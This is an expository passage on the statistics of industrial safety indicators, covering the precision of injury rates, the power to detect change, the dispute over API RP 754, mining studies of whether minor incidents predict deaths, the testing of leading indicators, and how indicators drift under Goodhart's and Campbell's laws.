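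The broader conclusion follows from the Poisson model, so it doesn't depend on the disputed data. To estimate a rate of 1.00 to within 0.05, a company needs about 300 million hours of work, which is a year's work for 150,000 people. Very few companies work enough hours in a year to justify reporting their annual rate to even one decimal place.

But a client can tell two contractors apart when their rates differ enough. In Hallowell and colleagues' own table of intervals, after a million hours each, a contractor with a rate of 5.0 has an interval from 3.39 to 7.38, and one with a rate of 1.0 has an interval from 0.43 to 2.34. The intervals don't overlap, so Hallowell and colleagues overstate their case when they call comparisons between companies invalid in nearly every practical circumstance. The "invalidity" in their title is also mostly a lack of precision.

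### Seven injuries against twenty-four

Most comparisons are closer than that one. In a hypothetical example from Hallowell and colleagues, Company B has 7 injuries in 980,000 hours and Company C has 24 in 6 million. Their rates are 1.4 and 0.8 injuries per 200,000 hours, so C appears nearly twice as safe.

The researchers calculate an interval of 0.69 to 2.95 for B and 0.54 to 1.19 for C. They say the two records are indistinguishable because C's distribution fits entirely within B's, but C's interval starts below B's. The intervals do overlap, but that doesn't show that the records are indistinguishable, because two rates can differ by more than chance would explain even when their intervals overlap slightly.

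A better method is to take the 31 injuries as given and ask how they would divide if both companies had the same underlying rate. B worked 14 percent of the combined hours, so each injury would have a 14 percent chance of being B's, and B's expected share would be 4.4 of the 31. The binomial distribution, which describes the number of successes in a fixed number of independent trials, gives a probability of about 0.13 that B would have 7 or more. The two companies are therefore still not distinguishable by the usual standard of 0.05. Hallowell and colleagues' conclusion was right, although their argument for it was faulty.

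The same method gives a 95 percent interval of about 0.8 to 4 for the ratio of B's rate to C's. B could be slightly safer than C or four times as dangerous, so the counts don't show that the companies are equally safe. A client choosing between them should look for other evidence, such as how each company controls its most dangerous work.

### How many events it takes to detect a change

Statistical power is the probability that a test will detect a real change of a given size. Suppose a site's managers want to know whether a new maintenance programme has halved the rate of leaks. They accept a 5 percent risk of reporting an improvement if the rate hasn't changed, and want an 80 percent chance of detecting a halving.

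A convenient approximation uses the square root of the count, which has a standard deviation of about ½ whatever the expected count is, as long as that isn't very small. The difference between the square roots of two independent counts then has a standard deviation of about 0.71. To meet both requirements, the expected difference must be 1.645 + 0.842 = 2.49 of these standard deviations, or about 1.76. If the site expects m leaks before the change and m/2 in an equal period after it, then:

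√m − √(m/2) = 0.293 × √m = 1.76

So m is about 36. The site needs about 36 expected leaks before the change and 18 after it. If the site starts at two leaks a year, that means 18 years of data before the change and another 18 after it.

The table below extends the calculation to other changes and larger counts. The column for 92 events a year matches the number of Tier 1 process safety events, the most serious class, at the 95 American refineries that reported to their trade association, the American Fuel & Petrochemical Manufacturers (AFPM), in 2022. The column for 399 matches the number of losses of containment at Texas City in 2002.

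| Change in the underlying rate | Expected events before the change | Time needed on each side, at 2 events a year | At 92 a year | At 399 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls by 10 percent | 1,174 | 587 years | 13 years | 3 years |
| Falls by 25 percent | 172 | 86 years | 2 years | 5 months |
| Halves | 36 | 18 years | 5 months | 5 weeks |
| Doubles | 18 | 9 years | 10 weeks | 16 days |

A doubling shows up sooner than a halving because it produces more events, but nine years is still too long to wait for a warning. The site could also check each year separately and raise an alarm at six or more leaks. This would give a false alarm in fewer than 2 percent of normal years, but if the leak rate doubled to four a year, the alarm would go off in only about one year in five.

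At Texas City, losses of containment rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. If the leaks were independent and the refinery was equally exposed to them in both years, the standard error of the difference is √(399 + 607), or about 32. The rise of 208 is about 6.6 standard errors. Even if clustering made the variance four times as large, the rise would still be more than three standard errors, so chance is a very poor explanation.

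The 5 percent standard is a convention, and it may not suit a major hazard, where missing a deterioration can do far more harm than a needless investigation. If the site accepts a 20 percent risk of a false alarm, it can detect a doubling with about 8 expected events before the change, or four years of data on each side. More checks also produce more false alarms. Someone who tests an indicator every month at the 5 percent level has a nearly even chance of at least one false alarm a year.

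Some warnings, like the very low temperatures at Longford, need a response whatever the statistics show. Manuel Gomez, director of recommendations at the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB), gave another example at the CSB's July 2012 hearing on safety indicators in Houston. He described a gasket that changes colour because hydrogen fluoride, a highly toxic chemical, is leaking through it.

### The dispute over API RP 754

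Gomez had come to the hearing to criticise API RP 754, the industry's four-tier standard. The CSB had hired a statistician from the research organisation RAND to find out what the counts in the top two tiers could show. Gomez (2012) reported in *Summary of CSB Evaluation of ANSI/API Recommended Practice 754* that a refinery with 2,000 workers would have one or two Tier 1 events a year, and estimated that roughly 80 percent of American refineries have fewer than 1,000 employees. At many sites, the rate would have to at least double before the counts could reliably show a change.

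AFPM's later figures support the statistician's estimate. In 2022 refineries reported 0.068 Tier 1 events per 200,000 hours, or about 1.4 a year for a workforce of 2,000 and 0.7 for one of 1,000. If anything, "at least a doubling" was optimistic, because a refinery with one or two events a year would need roughly a decade or more of data both before and after a change to detect a doubling with 80 percent power.

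The hearing transcript (CSB, 2012) also records Donald Holmstrom, who led one of the agency's investigation offices, asking how a company could pursue a 10 percent reduction in events that hardly ever happen. At two events a year, the company would need nearly 600 years to confirm that it had met that target.

The CSB formally concluded, in its *Recommendations Status Change Summary*, that the counts would probably be too small for individual sites and for "many or possibly most companies", and that the standard did not address statistical power. The board still classed the response from the American Petroleum Institute (API) as acceptable for the time being, because API planned to revise the standard. One of the board's three members voted against.

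Kelly Keim, an ExxonMobil engineer who had helped lead the work on the standard, replied for API. In his prepared testimony, *Process Safety Indicators for Major Accident Prevention* (2012), he argued that Tiers 1 and 2 are for comparing companies, while each site can learn most from its own Tier 3 and 4 measures. He added that companies were already combining their incident data to see which units and equipment were involved most often.

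In the discussion that followed, Keim accepted that serious events are "not terribly frequent" at any one company. He pointed out that Tier 2 has considerably more events, partly because it includes fires and explosions that cause as little as $2,500 in damage. His reply shows that the standard is useful for comparing the industry over time and for learning from incidents. But the manager of a single refinery can't use Tier 1 to tell whether the plant has become more dangerous.

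The two sides also disagreed about which events to count. Bill Hoyle, a CSB investigator, said the eight earlier releases from the Texas City blowdown stack would not have counted as incidents under the standard, because the material went to equipment designed to receive it. Keim explained that a release through a relief device goes into Tier 1 or 2 if it causes harm, and otherwise into Tier 3 as a challenge to a safety system. Kim Nibarger of the steelworkers' union objected that several other protections may have failed by the time a relief valve opens. Counting such releases in Tier 1 or 2 would have given sites more events to compare.

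### Pooling sites and years

A company can get larger counts by combining those from all its sites. Ten sites that each have two leaks a year have 20 a year between them, enough to detect a halving across the company with less than two years of data each from before and after the change.

But pooling can hide a problem at a single site. If the rate doubles at one of the ten, the company's total rises from 20 to 22. Detecting that rise would take about 65 years of data on each side of the change, compared with nine using the site's own count. The company therefore needs the pooled count to judge a policy that applies everywhere, and separate evidence from each site to find one that is deteriorating.

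Longer periods also help. AFPM recommends them because year-to-year comparisons of rare events can lead to premature conclusions. Its five-year averages show that the Tier 1 rate at refineries fell by 41 percent between 2011–2015 and 2018–2022. With 844 events in the earlier period and 468 in the later one, the fall is too large to be due to chance.

It is harder to say how much of the decline was a real gain in safety. The steepest single-year drop, 40 percent, came in 2016, when API changed the thresholds for Tiers 1 and 2. If companies applied the new thresholds to that year's events, part of the drop may have come from a change in what they counted. Over a long period, a company is also likely to change its equipment, management and even its business, so that the counts from the early years no longer describe the same plant.

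Both kinds of pooling need a denominator, since large sites have more events than small ones. API uses hours worked, which don't always rise and fall with the danger. Between 2018 and 2021 the number of Tier 1 events reported to AFPM rose only from 93 to 96, but the rate rose by 35 percent because hours fell by 23 percent. A refinery with fewer people on site may hold just as much flammable liquid as before. At the hearing, Gomez defended hours worked as a good approximation but agreed that a site might prefer the volume it produces or the hours a unit runs.

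### Counting more frequent events

To deal with small numbers, Gomez proposed counting more frequent events that could plausibly lead to a serious accident. His examples included small leak fires that crews control with steam, and releases too slow to reach the hourly threshold. A site with 50 such events a year could detect a doubling by comparing about four months of counts before the change with four months after it.

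The drawback is that the count depends more heavily on definitions and on people's willingness to report. The CSB's chairman, Rafael Moure-Eraso, recalled that the Texas City refinery had tried to define a near miss after the explosion. One definition produced as many as 23,000 reports a year and another a few hundred. Under the Poisson model, a count of 23,000 has a standard deviation of less than 1 percent, but that precision would be of little use if a reporting campaign could add several thousand reports. A company can reduce this problem somewhat by counting events that instruments record automatically, such as a liquid level rising above its limit.

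### Sampling the controls directly

A company can also check whether its protections are in place instead of waiting for events. *Measuring & Monitoring Safety Performance With High-Energy Control Assessments* (Oguz Erkal and Hallowell, 2023) proposes a way to do this for work that can kill or seriously injure someone. An observer visits a crew, lists every hazard with more than 1,500 joules of energy, and records whether each one has a "direct control". Above this level, a serious injury or death is the most likely result if the energy reaches a person. A 15-kilogram load has roughly this much energy after falling ten metres. To reduce the need for calculation, observers can use 13 icons for common hazards such as suspended loads and moving vehicles.

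A direct control must target the hazard in question. When installed, checked and used properly, it must remove the energy or reduce a person's exposure to below 1,500 joules. It must also work even if someone makes a mistake during the job, which rules out warning signs and training. The score is the share of high-energy hazards that have such a control.

In the worked example, a crew is using a crane to lower a shelter over a pipe. The observer finds nine high-energy hazards, including power lines and compressed gas. Five of them have direct controls, so the score is 56 percent. The power lines count as controlled because someone has switched them off. The four hazards without direct controls are the suspended load, the swinging load, a tracked machine and passing traffic. The only feasible control the observer can identify for any of these four is a solid barrier, which nobody has put up.

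A score of 5 out of 9 from a single visit is imprecise, with a Wilson interval of 27 to 81 percent. But Oguz Erkal and Hallowell estimate that a company making 100 safety observations a month could collect more than 1,000 assessments a year. If these were independent, a score of 56 percent would have a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, making it far more precise than an injury rate.

Assessments from the same visit are unlikely to be independent. In the example, all four failures involve the same missing type of barrier, so the nine hazards provide less information than nine hazards on nine different jobs. If every hazard on a visit had the same result, 1,000 assessments from about 110 visits would have a margin of error of 9 percentage points. The company should therefore base its margin of error on the number of visits. It should also choose crews and times at random so that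 observers don't mostly see work that is easy to reach or prepared for them.

The same approach works for process safety. At Buncefield, maintenance staff could leave a tank's high-level switch disabled by failing to lock its test lever. Suppose a company with 40 such switches checks every lever once a month and relocks any loose one so that the same fault isn't counted repeatedly. If the share of loose levers rises from 10 to 20 percent, about 160 checks before the change and 160 after it are enough to detect the rise with 80 percent power, provided the checks are roughly independent. The company can complete these checks in four months on each side of the change, without waiting for a tank to overflow.

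Oguz Erkal and Hallowell describe several limits of their method. Observers need training and will at first have to rely on their own judgement about what counts as a control. The researchers also expect people to manipulate the score if companies reward it, so they recommend using it to learn and improve, not to compare businesses. They call the method valid because it yields enough data, but acknowledge that nobody had yet tested whether a higher score predicts fewer serious injuries.

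## Testing whether an indicator predicts serious accidents

Even when an event is common enough for a company to detect small changes in its rate, those changes may reveal nothing about the risk of disaster. Much of the research on whether one kind of event predicts another starts from the injury pyramid, which the safety writer H. W. Heinrich published around 1930. In Heinrich's records, there were 29 minor injuries and 300 near misses for every major injury. Moore, Yorio and colleagues (2020), in *Heinrich Revisited*, note that later researchers have had no access to his database and don't know whether it covered one workplace or a whole industry.

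People use the pyramid to support three claims: that minor and serious accidents occur in a fixed ratio, that they have the same causes, and that a workplace with many minor accidents is more likely to have a serious one later. Each claim can be true without the others. For example, a large mine will usually have more sprains and more deaths than a small one because more people work there, so sprains could predict deaths even if the causes were entirely different. Such a prediction would be enough for an indicator, but a company that hopes to prevent deaths by preventing sprains also needs the causes to overlap.

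### Ratios and causes in American mines

American mines must report injuries to the federal Mine Safety and Health Administration, as well as some dangerous events that hurt nobody, such as roof falls and failures of hoisting equipment. In *Lagging or leading?* (2020), Yorio, Haas and colleagues used these reports to follow 24,910 mines from 2006 to 2017. For every death, the mines reported about 2 permanently disabling injuries, 129 injuries that led to lost or restricted workdays, 63 other injuries and 29 near misses.

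Near misses are rarer in these figures than either of the two milder kinds of injury, so the figures don't form a pyramid. This is probably because mines only have to report the more serious near misses. Any such ratio depends on how the categories are defined, so safety managers can't rely on a fixed one.

Accidents of different severity also have different causes. In Moore and colleagues' data from 2000 to 2012, handling materials caused 34 percent of lost-time injuries and 46 percent of permanently disabling ones, but it wasn't among the ten leading causes of death. Powered haulage caused 29 percent of deaths but only 10 percent of lost-time injuries. Roof falls accounted for 73 percent of near misses and 9 percent of deaths.

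Minor incidents may still be informative about severe ones involving the same hazard. According to Yorio and colleagues, Bellamy (2015) drew this conclusion from 23,000 serious reportable incidents and found that it held only within a hazard category. A mine operator worried about haulage deaths should therefore count haulage incidents and leave out strained backs. Moore and colleagues could not test predictions for each cause separately because there were too few deaths, even across 27,466 mines over 13 years.

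### Minor accidents and later deaths

Yorio and colleagues recorded whether each mine had at least one death in a given year and how many incidents it had reported the year before. They counted a year with several deaths as one fatal event, so that the Upper Big Branch disaster of 2010, which killed 29 miners, would not dominate the results. This left 413 fatal events. They then fitted a logistic regression for each kind of incident:

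log(odds of a fatal event this year) = B0 + B1 × (incidents last year) + B2 × log(hours worked this year)

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. For rare events, the odds are almost the same as the probability. The odds ratio, e^B1, is the factor by which the odds rise with each additional incident, for mines with the same hours. Moore and colleagues used the same method on 668 fatal events, with and without adjusting for hours.

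| One more incident last year | Moore and colleagues, unadjusted | Moore and colleagues, adjusted | Yorio and colleagues, adjusted (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 | 1.37 | 1.13 (0.83–1.54), not significant |
| Lost-time injury | 1.10 | 1.01, not significant | 1.02 (1.01–1.03) |
| Other reportable injury | 1.19 | 1.01, not significant | 1.04 (1.01–1.07) |
| Near miss | 1.08 | 1.02 | 1.03 (1.01–1.05) |

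Most of the apparent warning from a disabling injury disappears when the model adjusts for hours worked and the other kinds of incident. Moore and colleagues treat the unadjusted and adjusted figures as upper and lower bounds, because more hours worked also produce more injuries, and adjusting for them could hide part of a real effect. But managers already know how large their mine is and want to know what the injuries add, so the adjusted figure is more useful to them.

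The two studies' estimates for injuries differ less than their conclusions about which injuries matter. Yorio and colleagues' interval for disabling injuries is wide because such injuries are rare, and it includes Moore and colleagues' estimate of 1.37. The most consistent result is that near misses predicted deaths in both studies, but the studies share seven years of data, so they don't confirm each other independently.

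Neither study adjusted for the type of mine. Nearly half of the mines in Yorio and colleagues' sample produce sand and gravel, and 18 percent produce coal. Roof falls are a hazard of underground mines, which may also be deadlier for other reasons. Part of the link between near misses and deaths may therefore come from differences between types of mine.

Poplin, Miller and colleagues (2013), in *Enhancing severe injury surveillance*, reduced this problem by studying only bituminous coal mines, from 1996 to 2006. They adjusted for the number of employees and for whether the mine was underground, which by itself tripled the odds of a death. They graded injuries on a medical scale. A mine with one injury graded serious or worse had about twice the odds of a death the following year as a mine with none (odds ratio 2.02, interval 1.17 to 3.46). The odds ratio fell to 1.15 when they included moderate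 injuries and to 1.08 when they also included minor ones. Neither of these two results was statistically significant.

Severe injuries therefore seem to be a better warning of deaths than injuries in general. However, the definition of a severe injury did not exclude fatal ones, so the result may partly reflect one death predicting another. The researchers also read accounts of the 13 cases in which a death followed a severe injury at the same mine. In six of them, the injury and the death happened in similar circumstances, including two cases in which rock fell from the roof. The researchers did not check how often accidents at two unrelated coal mines would look equally similar.

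### Why other studies disagree

Hallowell and colleagues found no association between injury rates and deaths at the ten construction companies they studied, and concluded that the two occur for different reasons. They don't report how many deaths there were, how strong an association they could have detected, or a confidence interval. The null result is also less informative because they found that the injury rate is almost entirely random. If chance causes nearly all the monthly variation in the rate, that variation will not correlate with deaths, even if companies with more dangerous work have more injuries and more deaths.

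The mining studies mostly compared thousands of workplaces, some far more dangerous than others, whereas Hallowell and colleagues looked at trends within a small number of companies. Injuries could distinguish dangerous workplaces from safe ones even if changes in injuries over time at any one company meant very little.

Some researchers have found more deaths where fewer injuries are reported. Yorio and colleagues cite Mendeloff and Burns (2013), who found this pattern among American states, and several aviation studies in which more reported incidents went with fewer deaths. Differences in reporting are a plausible explanation. Where reporting is largely voluntary, a high count may mean that an organisation pays attention to its problems. American mines must report by law, so their counts probably follow actual events more closely.

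Moore and colleagues expect that reducing near misses and minor injuries will also reduce deaths, even where the causes differ, perhaps because the effort improves a mine's safety culture. Their data don't establish this, because the researchers compared mines that had more incidents with mines that had fewer, and did not test whether deaths fall when a mine deliberately reduces its incidents. Yorio and colleagues are more cautious, warning that a strict focus on minor incidents could take effort away from the risks that kill people.

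### What the mining results mean for a single mine

The 413 fatal events amount to about 0.23 percent of mine-years, or one fatal year in about 435. This estimate uses a total of about 180,000 mine-years, based on Yorio and colleagues' averages. The rate would be about 0.14 percent if all 24,910 mines had operated for all 12 years, but many did not.

Suppose a mine with this average risk has ten more near misses than usual. With an odds ratio of 1.03 for each, its odds of a fatal event rise by a factor of 1.03^10, or about 1.34. The probability of a fatal event rises from 0.23 to 0.31 percent, or about one year in 325. The mine will almost certainly have no deaths next year in either case, so no one could use its record to confirm that the warning was correct.

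Even this calculation assumes that a pattern found across mines also holds for changes at one mine. A mine in poor rock may have had many roof falls and a high risk of death for decades. If it has more roof falls than usual this year, its risk may have risen or the increase may be due to chance, and comparing it with other mines can't show which.

Poplin and colleagues' data show how a severe injury would perform as an alarm:

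| | Death this year | No death this year |
|---|---|---|
| Severe injury last year | 13 | 140 |
| No severe injury last year | 182 | 15,673 |

A death followed in 8.5 percent of the mine-years with an alarm and 1.1 percent of those without one. This comparison does not adjust for mine size and type, which explain much of the difference. No death followed 140 of the 153 alarms, and 182 of the 195 mine-years with a death had no alarm. An inspectorate with hundreds of mines could reasonably use the alarm to decide which ones to visit first, but a year without a severe injury should give a manager almost no reassurance.

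### Tests of leading measures

Researchers have also tested whether measures of precautions and attitudes predict accidents. Many of these tests use safety climate, which is employees' view of how their workplace handles safety and is usually measured with a survey. Offshore researchers often use oil and gas leaks as a stand-in for disasters. Røed and Vinnem call these leaks the most critical precursors of major accidents such as the one on the Piper Alpha platform in 1988. Leaks above 0.1 kilograms per second on Norway's offshore installations peaked just after 2000, at more than 40 a year.

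Kongsvik, Johnsen and Sklet (2011), in *Safety climate and hydrocarbon leaks*, compared a survey of 2,188 oil and gas workers with leaks at 28 offshore installations. Installations with worse survey scores had more leaks over the next 12 months, and the scores explained more of the variation in leaks than technical indicators did. This is some of the best evidence for a leading indicator because the outcome was leaks, which can lead to explosions, rather than minor injuries. But the study compared installations, so the sample size was 28. With a sample that small, a correlation has to exceed about 0.37 to be statistically significant at the 5 percent level, and a few unusual installations could change the result.

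The results from the chemical industry are weaker. Payne, Bergman and colleagues (2010), in *Leading and lagging*, used a survey of 7,728 employees at 62 sites of one manufacturing company. They correlated 12 survey questions with environmental releases, fires and property damage in the year before and the year after the survey. Of the 288 correlations in their tables, 15 were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about 14 if the tests were independent. Only 5 of the 15 concerned incidents after the survey.

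Chance probably doesn't fully explain the 15 correlations, because all were in the expected direction and 14 involved just two questions. Sites had fewer incidents where employees said that housekeeping was good and that managers promptly corrected safety problems. The strongest correlation, between housekeeping and later minor fires and explosions, was −0.44. However, Payne and colleagues used incident counts rather than rates, so large sites might simply have had both more incidents and worse housekeeping. The most serious incidents were too rare to analyse.

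Norwegian installations report how often equipment such as emergency shutdown valves, fire detectors and pressure safety valves fails when staff test it. Bellamy and Sol (2012), in *A literature review on safety performance indicators*, report that Vinnem and colleagues found no significant correlation between these failure rates and leaks. But some of this equipment, such as fire detectors, does not prevent leaks, so its failure rate could be an excellent indicator of the danger after a leak and have no relation to the number of leaks. An indicator should be tested against the event that its barrier is meant to prevent or limit.

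Norway's oil and gas industry is a good place to test whether indicators predict serious accidents because the Risk Level project has published annual results since 2001. The project covers injuries, precursors of major accidents, barriers, maintenance and safety climate (Vinnem, 2025, *Risk Level project in Norwegian oil and gas*). Researchers can therefore compare several indicators for the same industry over the same years.

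Few others have done this for process safety. Bellamy and Sol concluded in 2012 that it was generally not known how strongly indicators were related to safety. In *Process Safety Indicators, How Solid Is the Concept?* (2019), Swuste, van Nunen and colleagues still found little empirical research, and wrote that nobody had yet demonstrated the expected connection between leading and lagging indicators. Companies that adopt a standard set of leading indicators are therefore relying mostly on plausible reasoning.

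### Accidents also change the indicators

A serious accident can change the measures that are supposed to predict the next one. Lingard and colleagues (2017) collected five years of data from one infrastructure project and found that safety briefings, audits and observations of workers predicted later injury rates. But injury rates also predicted later changes in how often these activities took place, as Yorio and colleagues describe. If managers respond to injuries by holding more briefings, the number of briefings will be highest when the site has recently been dangerous. An analyst who compares briefings and injuries in the same month could then conclude that briefings cause injuries, even though allowing a longer delay might show that briefings prevent them.

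Safety surveys have the same difficulty. In Kongsvik and colleagues' study, survey scores were also related to leaks in the 12 months before the survey. If installations with many leaks one year tend to have many the next, a survey could predict future leaks just because employees remember past ones. To find out whether the survey adds anything, an analyst should predict next year's leaks from this year's leaks alone, then check whether including the scores improves the prediction.

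Mines that had a fatal event reported 67 percent more near misses in the following year than mines with the same hours and no fatal event (interval 25 to 122 percent). Injuries did not rise significantly. Yorio and colleagues infer that a death makes people more willing to report near misses, in which case a rising count could mean that people at a mine have become more alert. But fatal events are also more likely at the more dangerous kinds of mine, which may have had more near misses all along. Comparing each mine's reports before and after the death would help separate the two explanations.

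### Checks for when disasters are too rare

A company with a few sites will never have enough disasters to test its indicators in these ways. It can still check whether a believable path connects the indicator to the accident. Bellamy and Sol's first criterion for a good indicator is a link to the risk, usually a causal one. They describe how Webb (2009) and his colleagues at a chemical site in Carrington, England, asked staff what made them uncomfortable about process safety. Anyone who named a weakness had to give an example from experience of how it had created a risk.

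Each reviewer should separately write down the steps between the indicator and the accident before the group discusses them. Reviewers should also ask how the danger could grow without the indicator changing. For the tank switches at Buncefield, this might have led someone to ask what happened to the test lever after the testers left. People at one site often share a mistaken belief, as the maintenance contractor's staff did about the lever's padlock, so the group should include someone from outside, such as the equipment's manufacturer.

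The company can also compare the indicator with an independent measure of the same thing. For example, it could compare each site's reported maintenance backlog with the defects that a visiting team finds in a random sample of equipment. If both figures come from the same staff, they may agree only because the same people left out the same problems. A comparison of ten sites can detect only a strong relationship, because the correlation must exceed about 0.63 to be significant at the 5 percent level. But one large disagreement, like the one between the two figures for operator appraisals at Texas City, is reason enough to investigate.

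A third check is to test the indicator on past accidents. A team takes the data that existed before an accident, calculates the indicator for each month as staff would have done at the time, and notes when it would have crossed its alarm level. At Buncefield, a count of stuck gauges could have given about three months' warning, while the share of switches that failed their tests would probably have given none. At Texas City, liquid rose above the gauge's range in a high share of startups for years. A team looking for a sudden change might have missed this, and only a limit set in advance would have raised the alarm.

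A replay can also expose missing data. Bellamy and Sol describe Dutch inspectors' analysis of chemical incidents from 2008 to 2010. In more than half of the cases, staff could not have detected the deviations that led to the incident because nothing indicated them. A count of recorded deviations would have missed those deviations too.

The main weakness of replays is hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know the outcome to see earlier signs as clearer than they were. Every large plant has some numbers that are getting worse, and after an explosion it is easy to pick out the ones that fit. To limit this bias, the team should set the indicator and its alarm level before looking at the data, and test them on accidents that were not used to choose the indicator. It should also replay ordinary years at sites that had no serious accident.

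An invented example shows why the ordinary years matter. Suppose that an indicator would have raised an alarm before 8 of 10 past accidents, but also in 40 of 200 ordinary years. If a site has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a major accident each year, the chance of one in a year with an alarm is:

(0.8 × 0.001) ÷ (0.8 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 0.999) = 0.004, or 0.4 percent

In a year without an alarm, the chance of a serious accident is about 0.025 percent. An accident is therefore sixteen times as likely in a year with an alarm, even though 249 of every 250 alarms are false. Shutting the plant down after every alarm would be hard to justify, but sending someone to inspect the barrier would not be.

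## How indicators drift from their purpose, and how to detect it

An indicator that gave good warning of accidents ten years ago may not do so now. Indicator drift is a change over time in how an indicator's value relates to the risk. It is hard to notice because the value can look good throughout.

Take an invented plant that has 100 leaks in one year and 120 in the next. Staff report 60 percent of the leaks in the first year but only 40 percent in the second. The recorded count is the number of leaks multiplied by the share that staff report:

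100 × 0.60 = 60

120 × 0.40 = 48

Leaks have risen by 20 percent, but managers see an improvement because the reported count has fallen by 20 percent. At this lower reporting rate, leaks would have to rise by more than half from their original level before the count exceeded its own original level. If a new manager then persuaded staff to report 60 percent of leaks again, the count would jump from 48 to 72 with no additional leaks, and the new manager would probably be blamed.

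Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help detect drift. At one plant, a fall from 60 to 48 could easily be chance. If the same fall happened at ten such plants, the total would drop from 600 to 480, which is more than three standard errors. The company could then rule out chance but would still be wrong about whether its plants were getting safer.

### How the number and the danger come apart

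People sometimes leave events out of the records because they are afraid, as planners suspected at Texas City, or careless, as at Buncefield. Contractors also have a commercial reason. Many clients ask bidders for their recordable injury rate, and the answer can decide who gets the work. The Safety Mag's *Three key problems with that one safety metric*, an opinion article, argues that this makes even ethical companies reluctant to record borderline injuries. The argument is plausible, but the article has no data on how many injuries go unrecorded. A client could check by comparing a contractor's injury log with the site clinic's treatment records for the same workers.

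An event can also stay in the records but move to a category that counts for less. The Safety Mag mentions generous interpretations of "modified duties", the lighter work that an injured employee does while recovering. It also mentions companies that choose which contractors' hours to include when calculating injury rates. Adding the hours of people who do low-risk work lowers the rate without changing any injury record.

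Figures from the offshore drilling contractor Transocean (2011) show how much classification can affect an indicator. One of the company's two main safety measures was a "total potential severity rate", which graded each incident by the harm it could have done. The manager responsible for the rig assigned the grade and the company reviewed it. Before 2009, the method took account of mitigating factors, which reduced the 2008 rate by 22 percent, from 43.5 to 34.0. If managers gradually became more generous with such an allowance, a company could report steady progress for years even if its incidents were no less serious, though these figures aren't evidence that anyone at Transocean abused it.

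Measures of safety activity can drift because staff do more of the work but do it less well. Hopkins's *Thinking about process safety indicators* gives the example of a company judged on how many people it has trained, which can raise the number by shortening the course. The operator appraisals at Texas City, where the auditors' figure was far below the official one, may be another example. Nobody seems to have established whether the missing appraisals were rushed, merely signed off, or defined differently by the two sides.

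Organisations also direct effort towards whatever they count, even when all their records are accurate. Before the Texas City explosion, OSHA concentrated its inspections on workplaces with high injury rates, which would have sent inspectors to the wrong places even if every rate had been correct. Managers can misdirect effort in the same way when they move technicians from repairs to tests because only the tests are reported to the board.

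An indicator can drift from its purpose when the operation changes, even if people count exactly as before. In *The art of measuring nothing*, Lofquist (2010) discusses this problem in civil aviation, where accidents are so rare that good safety mostly means that nothing happens. He calls measuring safety by outcomes during a deliberate reorganisation "a difficult, and often fruitless, task". Managers can't tell from a run of uneventful years whether the organisation is still as safe as it was when those years began.

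Suppose an aviation organisation expects one serious accident every 50 years, and a reorganisation triples the risk. Its chance of going five years without a serious accident falls only from 90 percent to 74 percent, so its leaders could probably cite five such years as proof that the reorganisation had done no harm. They would do better to track what the reorganisation changed, such as staffing, experience and the time people have for handovers.

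Finally, a measure may reach the end of its scale. Once a site completes 100 percent of its tests on time, the figure can't rise any further, and it doesn't show whether the tests themselves are getting better or worse. The level gauge at Texas City had a physical version of this problem. Transocean's severity grades also had an upper limit. They ran from 1, for an incident that could have needed minor first aid, to 30, for one that could have killed, so an incident that could have killed one person got the same grade as one that could have killed everybody on the rig.

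### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Two well-known laws describe what happens to measures under pressure, though people often quote them in stronger forms than the originals. Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart stated that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". According to Campbell's law, the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more subject it becomes to "corruption pressures" and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".

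Goodhart's statement concerns a relationship between numbers that stops holding. Campbell adds that the activity itself may suffer, as when a company shortens its safety training to get more people through it. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) attributes the popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. That version is too strong as a practical rule, because a company that sets a target for repairing leaking pipes, and checks the pipes, may end up with fewer leaking pipes.

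In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways in which pressure on a measure can break its connection with the goal. They wrote with AI and public policy in mind, and they acknowledge that their categories don't match what Goodhart and Campbell originally discussed. The categories are still useful in safety work because they call for different remedies.

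The "regressional" variant can occur without any change in behaviour. An imperfect measure reflects both the quantity of interest and error, so choosing the best score also selects for favourable error. Suppose a client chooses among ten equally safe contractors, each with an expected four injuries over the period reviewed. The lowest of the ten counts will be about 1.3 on average. The client hires the contractor with that count, sees the usual four injuries on the next job of the same size, and concludes that standards have slipped. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable with any inexact measure, though the client can reduce it by using more data.

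In the "extremal" variant, pressure pushes the measure to values where the old relationship no longer holds. Among ordinary contractors, a lower injury rate may well go with safer work. But a contractor that reports no injuries in several million hours of heavy construction is more likely to have the worst records than the safest work. A client who insisted on a rate of zero because low rates are a good sign among ordinary contractors would be relying on a relationship that nobody had observed at zero.

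An intervention can also break the link directly, which Manheim and Garrabrant call the "causal" variant. Their example is a developer who uses measured wind speeds to plan so many windmills that they alter the wind. Suppose a refinery has too few technicians, so both tests and repairs are overdue. The number of overdue tests is then a fair guide to the state of the equipment. If the manager hires an outside firm to clear the backlog of tests, the number drops to zero, but the repairs are still just as late. Everyone has acted honestly, and the tests were worth doing, but the number no longer indicates whether repairs are overdue. Hiring technicians to do both would have improved the equipment as well as the number.

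The "adversarial" variant involves someone whose aims differ from those of the person using the measure. The standard illustration is a story, possibly untrue, about British officials in India who paid for dead cobras, which led people to breed them. A contractor does something similar when it needs a low injury rate to win work and sends an injured employee home, telling them not to see a doctor. More data won't fix this, because the false records will grow along with the true ones, so the client needs evidence that the contractor doesn't control.

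*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a forum post about an earlier version of this classification, objects that the regressional variant doesn't seem to be what the original law was about and that "adversarial" is too broad a category. Both objections have some merit. Picking a lucky contractor, for instance, is a statistical mistake that happens even if the contractors have never heard of the client's measure.

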